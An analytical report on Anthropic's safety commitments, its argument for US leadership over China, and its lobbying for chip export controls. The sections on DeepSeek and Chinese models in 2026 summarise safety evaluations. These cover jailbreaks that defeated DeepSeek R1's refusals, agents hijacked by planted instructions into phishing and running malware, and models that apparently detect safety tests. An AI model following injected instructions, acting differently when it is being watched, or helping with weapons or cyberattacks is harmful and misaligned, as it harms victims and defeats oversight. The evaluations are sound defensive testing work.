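# Anthropic's US–China Competition Argument and Its Commitment to Cautious Scaling

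## Anthropic's safety commitments and its case for democratic leadership

Anthropic is a US artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it is now one of the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two of its public positions bear on how fast AI should advance. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, Anthropic ties the training and release of more capable models to safeguards. In essays and lobbying, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argue that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should keep China from obtaining advanced chips.

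A company can, in principle, urge its country to stay ahead of China and also promise to hold itself back. If the best US models are far enough ahead of the best Chinese ones, a US company can stop for a few months to fix a safety problem and the US will still be in front. This is harder when the lead is short or unknown, because every month of caution then looks like a month given to China. So it matters exactly what Anthropic has promised and why it wants the US to lead.

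### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

The RSP began as a set of conditional promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post looking back on the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic calls the principle "if-then": if a model passes a certain level of dangerous capability, stricter safeguards must be in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force in 2025, words this strongly. It describes the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

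The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each tier covers both misuse by people with access to the model and theft of its weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model without Anthropic's controls. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand sophisticated attackers, but not states.

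Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. The company's concern was biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for the higher standard. Under its policy, however, that standard applies when a model reaches the threshold or when the company cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore released the model with classifiers, separate programs that scan what users ask and what the model answers and block material related to biological weapons. Amodei reports that in some models the classifiers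 account for close to 5% of the total running cost.

In this example, Anthropic could afford to follow the rule. It shipped the product and accepted a thinner margin. Anthropic says that it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that this may not remain true at higher levels. It cites a report by RAND, a US policy research organisation, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Better security would serve both of Anthropic's positions, since a stolen model gives a rival the capability and shortens the lead, but security is also the part of the promise that a single company is least able to keep.

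Anthropic also writes the rules that bind it, and it has changed them often. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect the month Opus 4 was released, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant risk came more from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from theft. The February 2026 rewrite went further and made part of the promise to delay depend on what competitors do. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ASLs now describe the safeguards on existing models, while for future models the company asks what argument a developer would have to make that its systems are safe.

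Anthropic also hoped the RSP would encourage other AI companies to compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Anthropic counts this as a success, along with laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such frameworks. Its examples include no Chinese developers, and it has relied on a different approach to China.

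### Chip export controls

Chip export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China and some other countries, or allow it only under licence. Withholding chips limits what Chinese developers can train and run now. Without the equipment, Chinese factories will also take longer to start supplying those chips themselves. Amodei would also withhold datacenters.

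His case for controlling chips starts from the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add training and compute (chips and the processing done on them). He calls the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple", little more than the right combination of data and raw computation. A formula that simple will not stay secret for long, but chips are physical goods, and a government can stop a shipment. Chips also matter after training, because a developer can use the same hardware to run the finished model, he projects as millions of copies at once. A country short of chips would therefore have weaker models and run fewer copies of them.

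Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. In January 2026, he thought it might be one or two years away, and possibly much further. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years.

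How much export controls can achieve depends heavily on that estimate. Amodei grants that they can hold China back for a few years at most, because it will eventually build its own chips. That delay would cover the years that matter if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but not if it arrives in 2038. He would keep the controls even then, arguing that China is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. Some argue that selling chips spreads American technology and so lets America "win". He replies that one might as well sell nuclear weapons to North Korea and boast that Boeing made the casings. This comparison assumes what the other side disputes, that a chip sold to a Chinese firm is above all a contribution to a weapon.

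### The entente strategy

The larger aim behind the controls predates the 2026 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, includes a section on peace and governance, where he was much less hopeful than he was about medicine. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace. It can help either side in a conflict, and he thought it likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, two of the autocrat's main tools. He concluded that democracies would need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they could set the terms on which it enters the world.

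Amodei's "current guess" at how to get there was an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. It would use the resulting, possibly temporary, advantage to achieve military superiority (the stick), while offering the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support (the carrot). Amodei likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition. If all went well, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the position they held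 at the end of the Cold War.

The passage is in tension with a policy of cautious scaling. "Scaling quickly" is one of the things the coalition has to do, and Amodei presents its advantage as a means of winning, without suggesting there that the coalition might use it to slow down. The best outcome available to an adversary is to accept a stronger power's terms. An official in Beijing who read the essay would have a fair reason to hurry, since China could avoid that position by not falling behind.

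### The restatement of 2026 and its limits on democracies

*The Adolescence of Technology* kept the aim and explained the fear behind it at greater length. Amodei's two main reasons are repression and military dominance. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse to be inhumane beyond some point. Powerful AI would remove that check, because a government could use it to read all communications, identify the disloyal and suppress them with automated weapons. A state that alone possessed powerful AI could also consistently outthink its military opponents. Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such a state, because its AI might find ways to detect missile submarines or disable the satellites that watch for launches. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and has both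 an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

Amodei's fears are urgent because he thinks the leading country may be able to keep widening its lead. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and each generation of models can help build the next. He wants to make sure that no authoritarian country reaches this feedback loop first. If he is right, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and coming second would be intolerable. But the same reasoning gives the Chinese government equal grounds to fear an American lead.

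Amodei also lists democracies as a danger, second after the Chinese Communist Party. He would arm them with AI, but thinks they should use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, and does not trust existing law to prevent them. He argues that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaching the Constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

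He finds fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for strategic decisions harder cases, because democracies have legitimate defensive uses for both. His main fear is a drone army that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation. He asks for great caution and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo strong enough that the worst uses would count as crimes against humanity.

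The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats the rule about not resembling autocracies as the essay's central demand. Amodei himself puts chips first, calling the refusal to sell them "perhaps the most important single action we can take". The difference has some bearing on caution, because all these limits concern what a democracy may do with AI, and a government could respect every one of them while its companies built AI as fast as they could.

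### Two readings of the lead

Amodei writes that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead". He also thinks stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue even if companies in democracies stopped. He proposes denying autocracies chips for a few years, which he says would give democracies a "buffer" to build powerful AI with more attention to its risks and still finish comfortably ahead.

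On what may be called the buffer reading of Anthropic's position, export controls lengthen the US lead over China, and the extra time goes into testing and safeguards. Anthropic also sets out this argument in its scenarios for 2028. On this reading, the company's lobbying against chip sales is part of its safety work, and someone who wants AI developers to be careful should want the controls too.

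The weak step in the argument is from a national lead over China to caution, because individual companies decide whether to wait. If US models were a year ahead of Chinese ones but Anthropic were only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google, Anthropic would still lose customers and standing by pausing. Amodei recognizes this problem and proposes to manage the race among companies in democracies through a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation. But he reports in the same essay that US policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation that Anthropic asked for. By his account, then, the US lead in early 2026 was smaller than it could have been, and no federal law required companies to use it for safety.

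The race reading draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It holds that chip controls and talk of military superiority persuade China that it is in a contest it must not lose, so China puts more money and urgency into its models and its chip industry. It adds that fear of China gives every US developer a reason not to stop, however large the lead, because a short lead seems too valuable to give up and a long one may be shorter than it looks. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the entente strategy, describes related reasoning among people who work on AI safety, in a camp he labels "Race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically hold that superintelligence is inevitable and argue from there for their own company or group. If several groups reason this way, none will slow down, even if all of them are sincere about safety.

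Amodei assumes that Chinese developers would push just as hard whatever Washington did. If he is right, controls provoke little that would not have happened anyway, and the part of the race reading that concerns foreign rivals is much weaker. He bases this assumption on two general claims, that the technology has enormous economic and military value and that nobody has a means of enforcing an agreement to stop. He makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where he thinks some global restraint may be possible because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. The effect on American developers does not depend on his assumption about China, because a company can point to China as a reason to keep going whether or not China is speeding up.

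The buffer and race readings predict different conduct. If the buffer reading is right, Anthropic should push for restraint at home about as hard as it pushes for chip controls, and it should accept delays of its own when the American lead is comfortable. If the race reading is right, Anthropic should respond to news of Chinese progress by calling for tighter controls and faster building without calling as strongly for care, and its promises to hold back should weaken as the competition gets closer.

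## The response to DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the language models DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 came close to the best US models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said it cost about $6 million to train. R1 built on V3 and reasoned through problems step by step before answering, much as OpenAI's o1 did. Anyone could download either model. R1 drew enormous public attention, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

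The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so many people saw a strong and apparently cheap Chinese model as a sign that the restrictions had failed. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told GZERO Media that the model showed the limits of the export control system. In the same article, Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that the controls had given Chinese developers a reason to find more efficient methods. If he was right, the policy had helped produce a stronger competitor.

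This was awkward for Amodei, who had published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal about two weeks before R1 came out. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) urged the incoming administration to lead in AI, strengthen export controls, and stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import US chips. It also welcomed Trump's plans to speed up data centre construction in the US. Amodei and Pottinger thought this was urgent because they expected gains in AI to compound, so that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades. Their only request about the dangers of AI itself was that the government assess the national-security threats of AI systems and how people might use them against Americans.

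### Why cheaper models did not change Amodei's mind

Amodei replied to the critics at the end of January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He started from the scaling laws. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

The cost of reaching any given point on this curve keeps falling, because developers find better algorithms and buy better hardware. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements were cutting costs by a factor of about four each year. He argued that companies still spend as much as before, or more, to move further up the curve, because smarter models are so valuable to them.

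Occasionally developers also find a new kind of training to scale. In 2024 this was reinforcement learning, which they used to make models reason at length about tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Companies were still spending little on it, and increasing that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. For a short time, any company with a good base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei thought R1 was an example of this and that V3 was the more impressive piece of engineering.

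He then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. Ordinary progress would since have made a model of that quality three or four times cheaper. Amodei also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading US models on the scaling curve. V3 could therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models and still have been on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, DeepSeek's $6 million was a fifth of that. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to US models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, but that the savings were far smaller than the headlines suggested. He considered it new and important that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

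The $6 million also covered only one training run. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had.

Amodei was judging a competitor and published no scores for the comparison. But later measurements by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, suggest a gap of about the same size. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as a US model released eight months earlier, and that the best US models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly that much. There is a separate dispute over how much of the gap export controls explain.

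### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei concluded from this that export controls mattered more than they had a week earlier. If developers turn every gain in efficiency into smarter models, each chip becomes more valuable, and a rival that uses its chips well becomes more dangerous when it gets more of them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought several US companies would certainly have the chips, but that China's access would depend on how well Washington enforced the controls. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

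DeepSeek's chips reportedly included H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the US banned them in 2023, and H20s, which were still legal but which Amodei wanted to ban. If DeepSeek also had H100s, those must have been smuggled. Amodei took the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s.

Amodei argued that if China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. He doubted that this would stay balanced, because he thought China could direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses of AI, and that its industrial base might then help it take the lead in everything. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", and for a time only the United States and its allies would have such models. Because AI can help build better AI, they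 might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Amodei's own figures allow a rough estimate of how long the lead might last. A developer with 50,000 chips has a twentieth as many as a developer with a million. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold each year, the smaller developer can reach the same level a little over two years later, provided that its methods improve as fast as everyone else's. This estimate leaves out any chips that China buys or makes in the meantime, but it is close to the two years that Amodei soon afterwards named as the largest gap he could imagine. A unipolar world would therefore be short-lived, unless the leading country used the time to pull away for good or to reach some kind of settlement. It would end even sooner if China stole the finished models, a possibility he did not discuss in the essay.

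### What the lead was for

Amodei wrote in the essay that the United States' lead might become lasting, but not what the country should do with it. He did not mention the RSP, safety testing or any danger from American models, or suggest that anyone use the extra time to go more slowly. His argument would have been the same if AI carried no risk of accident. The essay was short and about chips, and Amodei had written about safety elsewhere, so the omission is only weak evidence of his views. Still, the essay was his considered reply to the biggest news of Chinese progress so far, and it fits the race reading because he called for tighter export controls without also calling for caution.

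Amodei explained the link between export controls and caution in a February interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Schneider asked how Amodei, who had long warned about AI races, had come to support export controls. Amodei answered that when two countries are nearly even, it makes sense for both to keep pushing. If the United States were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He said a country could stay ahead by accelerating, which leaves it less time to be careful, or by holding back its adversary, which doesn't reduce that time. He expected to need some of both and admitted that the plan might be futile.

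Amodei also explained how a national lead could lead to restraint by individual companies. US developers all fall under the same law, so a legislature can require the same precautions of each of them. Opponents of AI safety bills had objected that China would pull ahead if America slowed itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct", but hoped it would no longer apply if the US lead were large enough. This is the full buffer reading, in which export controls make domestic regulation possible, among other things. It also means that opponents of regulation can quote Anthropic's chief executive in their support as long as they can doubt the size of the lead.

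In the interview, though not in the essay, Amodei also said that US–China competition was a large part of what Anthropic had in mind when it designed the RSP's security levels. ASL-4 and ASL-5 are meant to prevent states from stealing models. Amodei thought that keeping the most powerful models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging", but possible with help from US counterintelligence and from the models themselves.

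He expected less from agreement with Beijing. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that countries should seize that 10%. But he said the existing arguments that AI could be catastrophic were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce better evidence.

### The warning about biological weapons

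Amodei's one piece of safety evidence about DeepSeek itself came from Anthropic's tests of whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but thought models might be later that year or the next.

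Amodei's remark about blocks concerns a model's refusals, which are separate from its knowledge. A model without refusals does little harm if it lacks dangerous knowledge, and his caveat suggests that DeepSeek's model did not yet have enough of it to matter. His estimate of when this might change was at least consistent with Anthropic's decision that May to put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

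Amodei did not give enough detail for anyone outside Anthropic to check the result. He did not name the version of the model, say how many questions Anthropic had asked, or give scores for DeepSeek or any other company. He also did not say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's online service or a downloaded copy, a choice that can affect how often a model refuses. A company could publish a model's name and the share of questions it refused while keeping test questions about biological weapons secret, as it has good reason to do.

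At about the same time, Fortune (2025) reported on a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers drew the prompts from HarmBench, a public collection whose categories include cybercrime and chemical weapons. The same attack worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time on the other models, so at least one did nearly as badly as R1.

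The US government also had test results for R1. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested the model within a week of its release. The findings then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### CAISI's evaluation and its critics

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow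 these instructions than agents built on leading US models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

Martha Jones of Failure-First, a small AI safety research group, thinks the results are directionally correct but has several objections to the comparison. CAISI tried 17 jailbreaking techniques and reported the most effective one for each model, so the 94% is a worst case. It ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights but accessed the US models through their developers' services, which can filter both questions and answers. It also chose US models from companies that invest heavily in safety training.

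Her point about filters is important for comparing how carefully the companies trained their models, since filters may explain part of the difference. It matters less for assessing the risk of misuse. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without a filter, but the public cannot do this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, which means CAISI tested roughly what an attacker would have.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford attacked CAISI's evaluation as industrial policy presented as science. Hartford is not a neutral judge, since he makes AI models without safeguards, but the report was presented in openly political terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford is also right that the report contains no evidence of hidden malicious code in DeepSeek's models,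 although CAISI's summary does not claim any. He argues that the weak safeguards reflect a smaller budget for safety training, and that CAISI should have tested open-weight models from other developers. He calls OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak, but does not mention that CAISI included it among the US models it used for comparison. Testing a wider selection of open-weight models would still have made it easier to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of being Chinese.

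The Cisco and CAISI tests support Amodei's general claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in 2025, but they do not confirm his specific result. CAISI's summary lists no findings about biological weapons.

### Chinese models and Chinese safety testing in 2026

By 2026, evaluators were finding differences between Chinese developers. Neo Research, a group in Singapore, tried a three-year-old jailbreak on several models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

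CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. It covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. On sensitive questions about biology, it complied less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested but much more often than the US ones. The biology result comes closer to Amodei's original claim than anything in the 2025 evaluation, although CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also again compared downloaded Chinese weights with US services that had their filters on.

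In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

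Better refusal training has limited value for these models because, as CAISI notes, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards however the developer trained it. The same is true of American open-weight models. When safeguards are weak or removable, a US lead also gives defenders time to prepare, a benefit that Amodei did not mention in his January essay. If Chinese open-weight models trail the best US models by about eight months, defenders have roughly that long between a dangerous capability first appearing in a safeguarded model and its arrival in one whose safeguards anyone can remove.

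Chinese institutions do test for these risks. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety and security evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine of the models as medium risk and only four as lower, an unflattering result for the country's leading developers. CAICT has since launched a 2026 round and sought companies to take part through an industry alliance. It anonymises most of its reported results, so outsiders often cannot tell which model failed.

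Chinese developers themselves publish less. Jones cites Anthropic's count that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI labs had published safety evaluations. Since three had, the statement in Just Security that Chinese developers neither evaluate rigorously nor publish extensive documentation is somewhat too sweeping, though the general contrast with the leading US companies holds. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Sharing such methods would make Chinese models safer without reducing the US lead by much.

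### American-owned AI or safer AI

Some critics objected to the choice Amodei offered. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* (2025) described it as a choice between a world dominated by an all-powerful American-owned AI and a world dominated by a Chinese-owned one. Its writer would reluctantly choose the American version, but did not accept that these were the only options. US companies were also seeking military work, and OpenAI, for instance, had a partnership with Anduril, a defence technology company. The writer asked whether preventing America's own AI companies from turning the technology into a weapon would be a good place to start.

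Amodei had anticipated part of this in a footnote to his essay. He wrote that the goal was to prevent authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and that everyone should be able to share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. He told Schneider that a US company could, for example, run the model on its own computers and rent it to Chinese users for drug development or energy research, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. In the longer term, he wanted some form of international governance of AI, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength.

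This answers the charge that he wanted to keep the benefits of AI from China, but not the question about American restraint. Amodei objected to Chinese military dominance, but the op-ed he wrote with Pottinger had counted the chance to extend "American military pre-eminence" among the attractions of a US lead. A Chinese official would also find little reassurance in an offer of rented access that an American company could withdraw. Amodei did not set out limits on what democracies should do with AI until a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

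## The campaign for chip export controls

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek made a general case for export controls. Within weeks Anthropic was asking the US government for specific controls, and it kept asking while the government tightened some rules, dropped others and approved large sales to China. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing much of what the company wanted. It is harder to establish how much the controls have held China back.

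### Two filings in the spring of 2025

In March 2025 the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, a statement of the new administration's AI policy. Anthropic (2025) sent a long list of proposals, four of them under the heading "Hardening export controls to widen the U.S. AI lead".

The first was to control the H20, which Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at running one. Anthropic argued that the weakness in initial training no longer made the chip safe to sell. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from the successful attempts, so a developer can use chips that generate text cheaply to improve its models as well as to run them.

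Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they hosted data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. The agreement would require them to align their export rules with American ones, guard against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic's remaining requests were to lower the limit on what most countries could order without a licence, and to give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

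The US government began requiring licences for H20 exports in April 2025, a restriction Anthropic wanted, but agreed in July to let sales resume.

The submission discussed safety more than Amodei's essay had. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, and to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. To support this, it cited its own tests of DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the malicious intent was clear. It also wrote that developers like itself should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The government would first have to gather that evidence, but Anthropic wanted the chip controls immediately.

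Other proposals would have sped up American AI. Anthropic suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and a search across the whole federal government for work that AI could assist. It proposed these measures alongside export controls that were supposed to allow more time for caution, though Amodei had told ChinaTalk the month before that acceleration leaves less time to be careful.

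In April Anthropic commented on the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries, and strict controls on adversaries such as China. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its comment, supported the rule and again asked for more enforcement money. It also returned to the limit on unlicensed orders. A buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without permission, so a smuggler could place several orders just below the limit. Anthropic wanted the rule loosened in one respect, to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

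Anthropic predicted that by 2027 countries with older chips might pay ten times as much to train AI as countries with the latest American technology. It assumed that computing power doubles every two years. At that rate, a tenfold difference takes between six and seven years, so the figure applies to a country still using chips from about 2020. Chinese developers already had newer chips, some bought before the rules tightened and others probably smuggled. The prediction is best read as an upper estimate of what perfectly enforced controls could do.

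### Nvidia's reply

Anthropic's summary included stories of processors smuggled in a prosthetic baby bump and chips packed with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an Nvidia spokesperson mocked the idea that anyone could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI, and said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and experts at every level of the technology. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

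Export controls cost Nvidia sales, while Anthropic benefits if the Chinese developers it competes with have fewer chips. These financial interests don't determine whether either company's argument is right.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a more serious argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that US chip companies were being pushed out of China, the world's largest market, and that the Diffusion Rule would force them to retreat from the rest of the world too. Demand would remain, and Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, was already building AI data centres in other countries. On this view, controls weaken American influence and help fund Chinese competitors.

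In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, as Huang had wanted, two days before companies had to comply with it. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic praised the plan's proposals for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing. But Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still listed strict export controls among the "crucial next steps".

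### The Senate testimony and the H200

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for chip export controls before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. His main point in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) was that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor within US control that could let China close the gap in AI. He said China was ahead in electricity and manufacturing and had a deep pool of talent, but was clearly behind only in computing power.

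Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell-class chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation, and asked it to hold back the H200, one generation older. He emphasized chipmaking equipment even more. Buyers can stockpile chips and smugglers can move them, but a country with a full set of tools can make chips for years, and the tools are exceptionally hard to copy. He wanted US allies to match American restrictions on equipment and to stop supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories.

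He also asked Congress to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies use US chips and models remotely. Amodei had been less worried about this in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that the United States can cut off a rented chip at once, whereas a country that owns chips can make "model after model". But he added that a developer keeps whatever it has trained on rented chips, and that the practice would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale. By the end of the year, Anthropic evidently thought it was time to stop it.

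Later in December, however, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called the decision a big mistake and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He used the comparison again that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

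The comparison shows how much Amodei thinks is at stake, but it is a poor guide to policy on the H200. Nuclear weapons have one use, and nobody sells older models to approved customers. Chips can run both hospital software and surveillance systems, and the harm from selling them depends on how many are sold, how good they are and who gets them. Amodei himself considered quantity when he reasoned about DeepSeek. He could accept a Chinese company having tens of thousands of chips but feared China having millions.

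Amodei nonetheless took a risk by saying this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic. A company that only wanted to please its investors and the White House would have kept quiet, so his speaking out is some evidence that he means it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The total is more than seventeen times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025, and it approaches the scale that Amodei had said controls should prevent. But none of the chips had shipped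 by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

### The law in December 2026

Four bills would tighten the rules:

- The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
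- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for remote use of controlled chips when it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

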